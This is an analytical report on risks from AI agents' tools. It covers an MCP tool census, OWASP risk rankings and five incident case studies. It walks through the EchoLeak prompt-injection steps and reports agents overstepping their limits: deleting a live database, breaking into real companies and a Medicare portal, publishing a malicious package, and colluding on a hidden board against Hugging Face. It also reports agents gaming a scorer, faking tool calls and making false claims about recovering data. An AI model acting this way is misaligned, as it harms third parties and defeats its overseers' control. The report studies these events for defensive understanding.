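*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counts the public tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol. Stein, of AISI and the University of Oxford, searched GitHub and the Smithery registry for servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. After removing duplicates, unrelated code and unclear entries from 73,338 candidates, Stein had 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

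A language model then sorted the tools by whether they read data, reason about it or change something outside the agent. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning classified samples without seeing the model's answers, and their answers matched the model's 81% of the time.

| Kind of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching for event tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
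| Reasoning | Working through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Sending cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of the published tools only read data, but action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Tools that control a web browser or a whole computer accounted for much of the increase. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same census, gives a starting share of 24%, which makes little difference to the trend.

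However, the trend is based on downloads, so it shows that people increasingly install tools that can act, but not how often agents act. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures. Because people download whole servers rather than single tools, the calculation treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a mail server has one tool for reading messages and three for sending, moving and deleting them, each installation counts as 75% action, even if the agent only reads messages. Stein also warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

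### How many tools are high-stakes?

To estimate the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations in O\*NET, a US government database of jobs. In one O\*NET survey, workers rate how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation. Stein counted an occupation as high-stakes if it scored above 75 out of 100. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administrator, and relatively few support low- or high-stakes ones.

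Finance is the main exception, with more action tools than expected given its stakes. The number of servers that can make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, or about 8% of all servers in the census. The total number of tools grew 36-fold over the same period, so payment servers seem to have spread about as fast as everything else, and these figures are not evidence of an overall shift in agents' tools towards payments.

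Rating a tool's stakes by its occupation can overstate or understate them. Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorize prescriptions, so a tool for a high-stakes job may do only low-stakes work. A tool that deletes files would probably belong to a medium-stakes computing job, but it could delete a company's only copy of its accounts. The census also covers only public tools, and companies may keep their more consequential ones private.

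### Exposure is not harm

Stein identifies five changes in agents' tools that could increase risk, and measures each of them:

- Tools act instead of only reading, as the rise to 65% of downloads suggests.
- Tools work in open environments, such as the web, instead of through one narrow connection. These general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of their downloads involved action.
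- Tools support higher-stakes work, with payments as the clearest example.
- People use tools across more kinds of work and more regions. Here, the data mostly show concentration: software and IT account for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads, and about half of the downloads with a known location came from the United States.
- AI systems help write the tools. The share of new servers with signs of this rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, so human effort limits the supply of tools less than it did.

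These changes create more opportunities for something to go wrong, but the number of harmful failures also depends on how often each use fails. Monthly downloads grew 175-fold, from about 80,000 to 14 million. If use grew as fast, a hundredfold drop in the failure rate would still leave 75% more failures, while a thousandfold drop would reduce them by more than 80%. The census contains no failure rates, and Stein writes that "we do not measure risks directly".

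It also leaves out how companies configure their agents. The same payment server can run with an employee's own limit or with a service account's much higher one, and only the second allows control amplification. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. At the 2% error rate per step in the earlier example, a ten-step job succeeds about 82% of the time, far more often than a fifty-step one. A company could install a powerful action tool and still keep its agents' chains short.

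Stein also considers cascades across whole sectors, such as many financial agents withdrawing money at once, but describes such structural risks as mostly theoretical so far.

### What security advisories count

A security advisory is a public notice of a flaw in a piece of software. OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* draws on a survey of 53 agentic projects. According to Help Net Security, 28 of them are coding agents, and these five projects have the most advisories:

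| Project | Type | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | Workflow platform | 57 |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | 22 |
| AutoGPT | Agent framework | 15 |
| Dify | Platform for building AI applications | 13 |
| Roo-Code | Coding agent | 11 |

The table gives only weak support to Help Net Security's claim that the counts show how far coding agents dominate the new attack data. Claude Code and Roo-Code together have 33 of the 118 advisories (28%), while n8n alone has almost half. Coding agents may account for some of the advisories outside the top five as well, but they make up more than half of the projects surveyed, so a large share would not show that they are unusually dangerous.

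An advisory exists only if someone looked for a flaw, found it and reported it, and the project published it. Suppose researchers find half of one project's 40 flaws and its maintainers publish 90% of those, which gives 18 advisories. Another project has 200 flaws, but few people examine it, so researchers find 5% and the maintainers publish half of those. It will have five advisories and look safer, although it has five times as many flaws. Popular projects attract more researchers, and companies with security teams are more likely to publish what those researchers find.

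Advisories also differ in severity, and a simple count gives a minor flaw the same weight as one that lets an attacker take over a computer. Frequent releases make comparison harder still. Seven of the surveyed projects release new versions at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours, so a flaw may appear and disappear before anyone reports it. Advisory counts are a poor basis for choosing the safest product and are most useful to someone who already runs one of these products and needs to know what to update.

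OWASP also maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its agentic list, based on a judgement about what prompt injection can lead to. Help Net Security takes the mapping as evidence that prompt injection links most of these incidents, but a single planted email could be relevant to all six categories, and so could an attack that nobody has ever carried out. In the incident data that OWASP collected for its separate list on language-model applications, prompt injection ranks only twelfth.

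### Combining votes with 6,639 incidents

OWASP based earlier editions of the language-model list on expert judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, the project gathered 7,714 records and used classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The records came from three sources on software vulnerabilities (the public CVE register, GitHub's security advisories and the OSV database) and one on harms from AI (AIAAIC). The experts' vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incident data for 25%. The project leads chose this weighting so that one noisy year of data would not overturn the judgement of practitioners, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*.

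The number of people behind that judgement is less clear. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the list, and several press accounts describe hundreds of voters. But RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026), a post by one of the list's two leaders, describes the expert side as a survey of roughly 29 practitioners. Both OWASP's and RockCyber's figures can be correct if most contributors wrote or reviewed the text rather than answered the survey, but three-quarters of the ranking would then depend on about 29 people.

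RockCyber also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 for agreement between the vote and the incident data. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to moderate.

| Risk | Experts' vote | Incident data | Place in the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Twelfth | First, as in 2025 |
| Excessive agency | Broad agreement with the data | Broad agreement with the vote | Third, up from sixth |
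| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | Seventh, up from ninth |

Excessive agency is the entry closest to tool misuse and control amplification. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk where expert opinion and data match most clearly. This is some evidence that excessive permissions do damage in practice, not only in tests. But Zenity supports the OWASP project and works in the same field, and a rank does not measure the number of incidents.

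The result for misinformation is relevant to cascades. OWASP's leads argue that a model's wrong answer can now set off a tool call or mislead another agent. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by a security vendor, gives the example of an assistant that invents a vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, so an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The catalogues discussed earlier gave little attention to accidental errors that spread, and the data suggest that this was a mistake. But the misinformation category also covers chatbots that give customers wrong information, and the published ranks do not show how many wrong answers led to a wrong action.

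### Why are there so few recorded prompt injections?

OWASP attributes the low rank of prompt injection to a "defense effect". Companies work so hard to block these attacks, the argument goes, that few successful ones reach the databases. Invicti calls this the main reason that prompt injection kept first place, and a simple calculation shows why it may have mattered. If OWASP had averaged the ranks, prompt injection would have scored

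0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75,

and any risk that came second in both would have scored 2 and beaten it. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure, which finished second, as the one entry on which the vote and the data fully agree. OWASP therefore probably combined something other than ranks, or made an allowance for prompt injection. If it made an allowance, the defense effect helped to decide the ranking and needs good evidence.

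The number of prompt injections in the data is a product of several factors:

attempts × success rate × share noticed × share recorded × share labelled as prompt injection.

The defense effect, which concerns the success rate, is plausible because laboratory tests show newer models resisting many more attacks. However, companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, and these still rank high in the data. Steve Wilson, the list's other leader, told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them, which also seems to conflict with this explanation. Even so, defenses outside the model, such as tight permissions, could keep a successful injection from doing enough damage to be reported.

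The low rank may instead mean that experts overestimate the risk. Criminals may rarely use prompt injection while ordinary phishing and stolen passwords still work. Red-team exercises can't show whether this is true, because their organizers recruit the attackers.

Companies may also fail to notice attacks. RockCyber points out that an agent following a planted instruction produces no crash or error message, only a fluent and confident answer. In the 2026 red-teaming competition, agents' final replies often hid the harmful action.

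RockCyber's main explanation is that the databases were built for a different kind of problem. A CVE entry describes a flaw in a specific version of a product. In a prompt injection, the model may be working as designed, so there may be no faulty version to name or patch to release, and the vendor may not accept that anything is broken. Labelling could lower the count further. If hidden text in an email makes an agent send out old invoices, a classifier could reasonably file the case under sensitive information disclosure.

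The mismatch with the databases is the best-supported explanation of these, because it follows from how CVE entries work and does not rely on guesses about attackers or defences. It explains why some undercounting occurs, but not how much, so it is not enough to establish that prompt injection should rank first.

Better data could distinguish between the explanations. If defenses have a large effect, companies' filters should be blocking many attempts, and products without filters should have more incidents. If experts overestimate the risk, the filters' logs should contain few serious attempts. To test the labelling explanation, OWASP could reread a sample of the cases it filed under other risks and count how many began with a planted instruction.

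### Telling the three categories apart

OWASP sorted the 6,639 incidents by the risks in its language-model list, which doesn't separate tool misuse, cascades and control amplification. In that list, excessive agency covers both an agent that misuses a permitted tool and one that exceeds its user's authority. Invicti reports that an appendix maps these risks to the agentic list, but the mapping can't show whether a particular incident involved a misused tool or exceeded authority.

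A vulnerability database describes flaws that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has, so many of the "incidents" may have harmed nobody. The AIAAIC records start from a harm instead. Neither kind of entry necessarily includes the details needed to apply the three categories: the tool call, the output it relied on, the credential it used and the authority of the person who made the request.

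New reporting laws will add records but may not fill this gap. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, explains that since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The law applies to products, not to how a company deploys an agent. If an accounts department gives its assistant a service account with too high a limit, the product has no vulnerability for the manufacturer to report. Any rise in reports after that date may reflect the new duty rather than greater danger.

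Researchers could learn more from the existing records by applying the three tests to a random sample. About 400 cases would be enough to estimate each category's share to within roughly five percentage points, if the records contained the necessary details. Counting the cases without those details would show how often published accounts cannot be classified.

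## Incident reports and how they would be classified

For some incidents, the people or companies involved have given step-by-step accounts, which are better records than a database entry. These accounts make it possible to apply the three tests: whether one call was wrong on its own, whether correcting an upstream output would have removed the harm, and whether the requester could have caused the effect alone. Of the five cases here, one is an attack through an email, one is an accident, and three involve agents that broke into outside systems while their developers were testing them.

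### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. The attack had four steps:

1. An attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. They read like advice to a human, which helps them get past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, and Copilot's search returns the email along with internal documents.
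3. The model follows the instructions and writes sensitive details from those documents into the address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker.

The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, and it needed no tool for sending mail because loading the image sent the data out. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim Security published it and said it knew of no affected customers, so EchoLeak is evidence only that a leak was possible.

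EchoLeak is tool misuse, provided that loading an image counts as using a tool, because a reviewer who saw internal data in the address of an outside image would stop the request. It is not a cascade, because there was no earlier output to correct. The search step correctly returned a real email, and the request for the image was itself the error. It is not control amplification either, even though the attacker gained a great deal. That test compares the effect with the authority of the person the agent acts for, and the employee could have read the same documents and loaded the same address.

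OWASP's launch post gives EchoLeak as its example of agent goal hijack (ASI01). That label describes how the attack began, while "tool misuse" describes what Copilot did.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database without any attacker being involved. Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software companies, was building an application with the assistant and had told it to change nothing without his permission. But the assistant had access to the live database, and his written instruction was the only safeguard. It ran a command that erased records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

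The deletion was tool misuse because a reviewer who knew about the instruction would have stopped it. Lemkin could have deleted his database himself, so there was no control amplification.

It is harder to tell whether the deletion was the end of a cascade, because the public evidence consists mostly of Lemkin's posts and screenshots and a response from Replit's chief executive. The assistant wrote in the chat that it had panicked when a database query returned nothing. If a misleading query result set off the deletion, correcting that result would have saved the data. But a model writes such an explanation after it acts, and the explanation may not match what caused the action.

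The false claim about restoring the data is a clearer example of how an error could spread. If Lemkin had believed it, the error would have passed through a person instead of another agent, and he would have lost the data for good.

OWASP's launch post classifies the Replit incident under rogue agents (ASI10). Tool misuse (ASI02) seems a better fit, because nothing in the public record shows the assistant pursuing a goal of its own. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which is a sensible fix under either classification.

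### Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. In each test, Claude had to find a hidden flag by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and it set no limits on where to look. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that provided the tests, the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what three models did next:

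- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target, but it found a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It broke in, extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. This happened in four separate runs. In all four, the model's written reasoning eventually recognized that the system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
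- Claude Mythos 5 found instructions that told the fictional company's developers to install a software package that did not exist. It created a malicious package with that name and published it in a real public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model collected and used to get further in.
- An internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

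Every run contained calls that a reviewer would have stopped if they had known who owned the target. The models also gained access that nobody at Anthropic had, so these cases count as control amplification as well as tool misuse.

Under the test, the false statement about internet access does not count as the start of a cascade, because people wrote it and it was not the output of a step in the system. Mythos 5 comes closer to a cascade because it produced an error of its own. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, and never reconsidered. When automated scanners began installing the package, it interpreted them as part of the exercise. If it had correctly concluded that the internet was real, the later steps would probably not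 have followed.

Anthropic considers these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), describes a malfunction caused by misconfiguration, but the monitor's summary is AI-generated and the OECD does not treat it as an official view.

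Anthropic's label is fair for how the incidents began. An OpenAI model made a similar mistake in one of Irregular's tests, which suggests that the setup could mislead models from different developers. The label fits less well once Opus 4.7 had recognized that a system was real and carried on. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour in the lengths it went to. The model needed an email account to register its package and a phone number to get the account, so it tried to obtain money for the number.

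### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the website where Services Australia publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI had asked the agent, as part of an internal evaluation, to research public spending on medicine. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around this.

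The agent had no private account or password. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting, describes an email in which OpenAI told the agency that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting interface. The agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that OpenAI says the agent saw only aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. The Australian government has found no sign that the agent reached patients' records.

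The call that bypassed the refusal was wrong on its own. The refusal was accurate and the agent had received it, so there was no false output to correct. The OpenAI staff who set the task had no right to open the files, so the incident was control amplification as well as tool misuse.

Unlike the invoice assistant, which had a powerful service account from the start, OpenAI's agent had no special authority over the portal. The server had that authority, and the agent got the server to use it. The confused deputy was therefore the server, which was ordinary software, and the agent was the requester. Limiting the agent's credentials would not have helped, because it didn't use any. The portal's owner could have fixed the flaw, or OpenAI could have restricted what the agent could send to outside sites.

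Little information about this case is public. TechRadar relays the government's statement that the system itself was not compromised, which is hard to reconcile with the agent having written files to an internal server. In late September, the government was still checking whether the agent had reached three other systems, one at a national health statistics agency and two at state bodies. By 3 October, Bot Mutiny was reporting that the agent had reached four government systems in total. The Australian Signals Directorate is leading the investigation.

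### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best documented of the five. OpenAI wrote a technical report on it, and METR, a safety organization that evaluates AI models, wrote an outside study, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization.

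OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to obtain a flag by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access but shared a service for downloading software packages. The two reports give this sequence:

- In May, agents in training runs that could not get files they needed began leaving notes for each other in the shared service. The login that OpenAI had given them for downloading packages was enough to do this.
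- On 26 June, agents used a flaw in the service to gain administrator rights. An alert the next day led staff to the agents' message board, but they let the test continue. OpenAI rebuilt the service after it crashed on 4 July.
- On 8 July, agents in new runs reached the internet through the rebuilt service and started another message board.
- On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board.
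- On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal its own credentials. Others copied the method, and by the afternoon agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- On 12 and 13 July, agents gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems and copied private data, including four private code repositories. Hugging Face then locked them out.

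METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. A given unsolved task was therefore about

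(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Impossible tasks were probably a major cause, although agents also work longer on hard tasks and so have more time to find a message board.

### The results side by side

The table splits Anthropic's three incidents into two rows because only Mythos 5 relied on its own earlier error. The OWASP labels, except those for EchoLeak and Replit, are judgements about which entries are closest.

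| Incident | Is one call wrong on its own? | Would correcting an upstream output remove the harm? | Could the requester have caused the effect alone? | Category | OWASP label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes, if loading an image is a call | No | Yes | Tool misuse | Goal hijack (ASI01) |
| Replit | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Tool misuse, possibly a cascade | Rogue agents (ASI10), though tool misuse (ASI02) fits better |
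| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 and the test model | Yes | No | No | Tool misuse and control amplification | Tool misuse (ASI02), privilege abuse (ASI03) |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | Yes | Probably | No | All three | Tool misuse (ASI02), privilege abuse (ASI03) |
| Medicare portal | Yes | No | No | Tool misuse and control amplification | Tool misuse (ASI02) |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Partly | No | All three | ASI02, ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI10 all apply in part |

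The answer in the first column is always yes, so calling these incidents tool misuse does little to tell them apart. This is probably because incidents tend to become public when they contain a step that anyone would call wrong, such as deleting a database or breaking into a system. A misread currency that spreads through several ordinary payments has no such step and is unlikely to make the news.

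In the answers about the requester, "could" refers to permission rather than skill. A skilled researcher at OpenAI might have been able to break into Hugging Face by hand, but would not have had permission to do so. These agents entered private systems that the people running the agents had no permission to enter, whereas the agents in the UK AI Security Institute's July runs mostly used services that are open to anyone.

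The row for Mythos 5 omits OWASP's supply chain entry because that entry covers tampered components that an agent loads. In this incident, the model itself published a malicious package, which affected a third party's scanner. Several OWASP entries are limited in this way, since the list mainly describes risks to the company that runs an agent and covers harm to third parties the agent attacks less fully.

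### Where the Hugging Face labels are contested

The attack does not fit the earlier definition of a cascade, which starts from an error or a corrupted output, although it drew in hundreds of agents within hours as a cascade might. Most of the information that spread was accurate, including access tokens and techniques that worked. None of the three categories covers harm that spreads through accurate information.

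The board also contained a false claim about scoring. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks, but they concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that a scorer would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. One agent passed this on to its successor, describing the scorer as "STRICT_CAUSAL". METR's understanding is that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and received full marks.

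Much of the activity on the board, including the attack, was an attempt to get around this imaginary scorer. If someone had corrected the claim, the agents would have cheated on their test but probably left Hugging Face alone. By that reasoning, the attack was partly a cascade. But many agents could read the same paper and make the same mistake, so correcting one message might not have been enough, and nobody has rerun the test to find out.

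Insecure communication between agents (ASI07) fits in one sense, since the agents used a channel OpenAI had not meant to provide. But the entry is mainly about attackers who forge or alter messages, and the agents took some care to prevent that. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 of them published keys for signing their messages. The problem was that the channel existed at all, and making it more secure would have helped the attack.

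"Collusion" is probably the best single word for what happened, because the agents worked together against the interests of the company that ran them. None of OWASP's ten titles includes collusion, so a company using OWASP's list would have to classify the event under several entries.

The label also depends on whether one looks at the group or at a single agent. No outside attacker redirected the group, so under Politano's scheme its behaviour would be an autonomous policy violation. But many agents joined after reading an assignment from another agent, which METR notes they may have taken as an instruction. For each of these agents, the event resembles a prompt injection with another agent as the attacker.

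Accounts of why the agents attacked have changed. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models did not know they were hacking and were only completing a task, and quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later read the agents' reasoning and found that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they tended to help their peers. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, whereas METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

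The three tests don't depend on motive, so the categories in the table stay the same whichever account is right. Motive does matter for whether the "rogue agents" label fits and for how to prevent such incidents. If the agents were trying to study the scorer, keeping answers off the internet would do little to stop them, but telling them accurately how the test works might. Removing impossible tasks would help under either account.

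### What case reports can show

A detailed case report can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, which is enough to fix a particular weakness. The Hugging Face reports show that agents could create a message board using a login meant only for downloading packages, because they all used the same service. A company that gives its agents a shared cache, folder or ticket system can check for the same weakness without knowing how often agents exploit it.

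Case reports cannot show how common a failure is. Anthropic's report is unusual in giving the total number of runs reviewed. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but doesn't state how many of the 141,006 used the misconfigured tests. If only 1,000 did, the rate among them would be 0.6%, more than a hundred times as high.

The Hugging Face figures are also hard to turn into a rate. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but OpenAI removed the exact number from METR's report. If there were 20,000 or more, the 700 attackers made up at most 3.5%. Even an exact rate would mean little, because the agents influenced each other and might not have attacked at all without the message board.

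The timing of these disclosures is also misleading. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to begin a review, and led OpenAI to begin the one that found the Medicare break-in. As a result, several incidents became public within ten weeks, although some had happened months before. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, similarly argues that the first two disclosures, which came nine days apart, did not establish an industry pattern.

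Reports may also undercount incidents, because some victims probably still don't know about them. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed the break-in, and Services Australia learned about its own from OpenAI's email. Hugging Face did detect the attack by itself.

Comparisons between models are weak for the same reasons. Anthropic notes that only the newest of its three models stopped after recognizing a real target, but is cautious about reading much into this. That model stopped in a single run of a different task, so the result could easily be due to chance.

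### What the reporting company leaves out

All three 2026 cases became known largely through the company whose agents caused them. The company holds the logs and decides what to look for, when to publish and how much to include.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's technical report had called the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a group of agents "acting offensively without authorization". The wiki incident may contradict that claim, depending on what the agents did there, but readers of the technical report had no way to consider this.

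Delay is another problem because evidence can disappear, particularly if an agent has changed files. TechRadar reports that OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and took another 30 days to notify the agency, through a public mailbox. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. According to Bot Mutiny, government staff read the email on 11 September but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra, based on emails and text messages.

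OpenAI did publish facts that reflect badly on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that the technical report shows the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI also admits in the report that training sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing their surroundings. These disclosures make the report more credible, because a company concerned only with its reputation would have left them out.

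OpenAI's claims about its products are harder to assess. The company reports that its standard instructions and software can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. That figure comes from preliminary experiments that OpenAI designed after the attack, and METR had no mandate to check it.

METR's study is more independent, but it also had limits:

- OpenAI set the period, and the two organizations agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. METR examined mainly 7 to 13 July and did not cover the origins of the behaviour in training, OpenAI's response or its planned fixes.
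- OpenAI could remove any non-public information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.
- METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that its wish to keep companies willing to invite investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.
- The transcripts were too long for people to read in six days, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found errors in its analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception.
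- About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to detect.

These limits matter more for the causes than for the sequence of events, which Hugging Face and OpenAI could partly check against each other's records. OpenAI says unauthorized probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, but outsiders cannot inspect that run. METR has called for independent investigators to examine whether they can trace such behaviour to particular training runs and whether the developer's fixes would address it. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.
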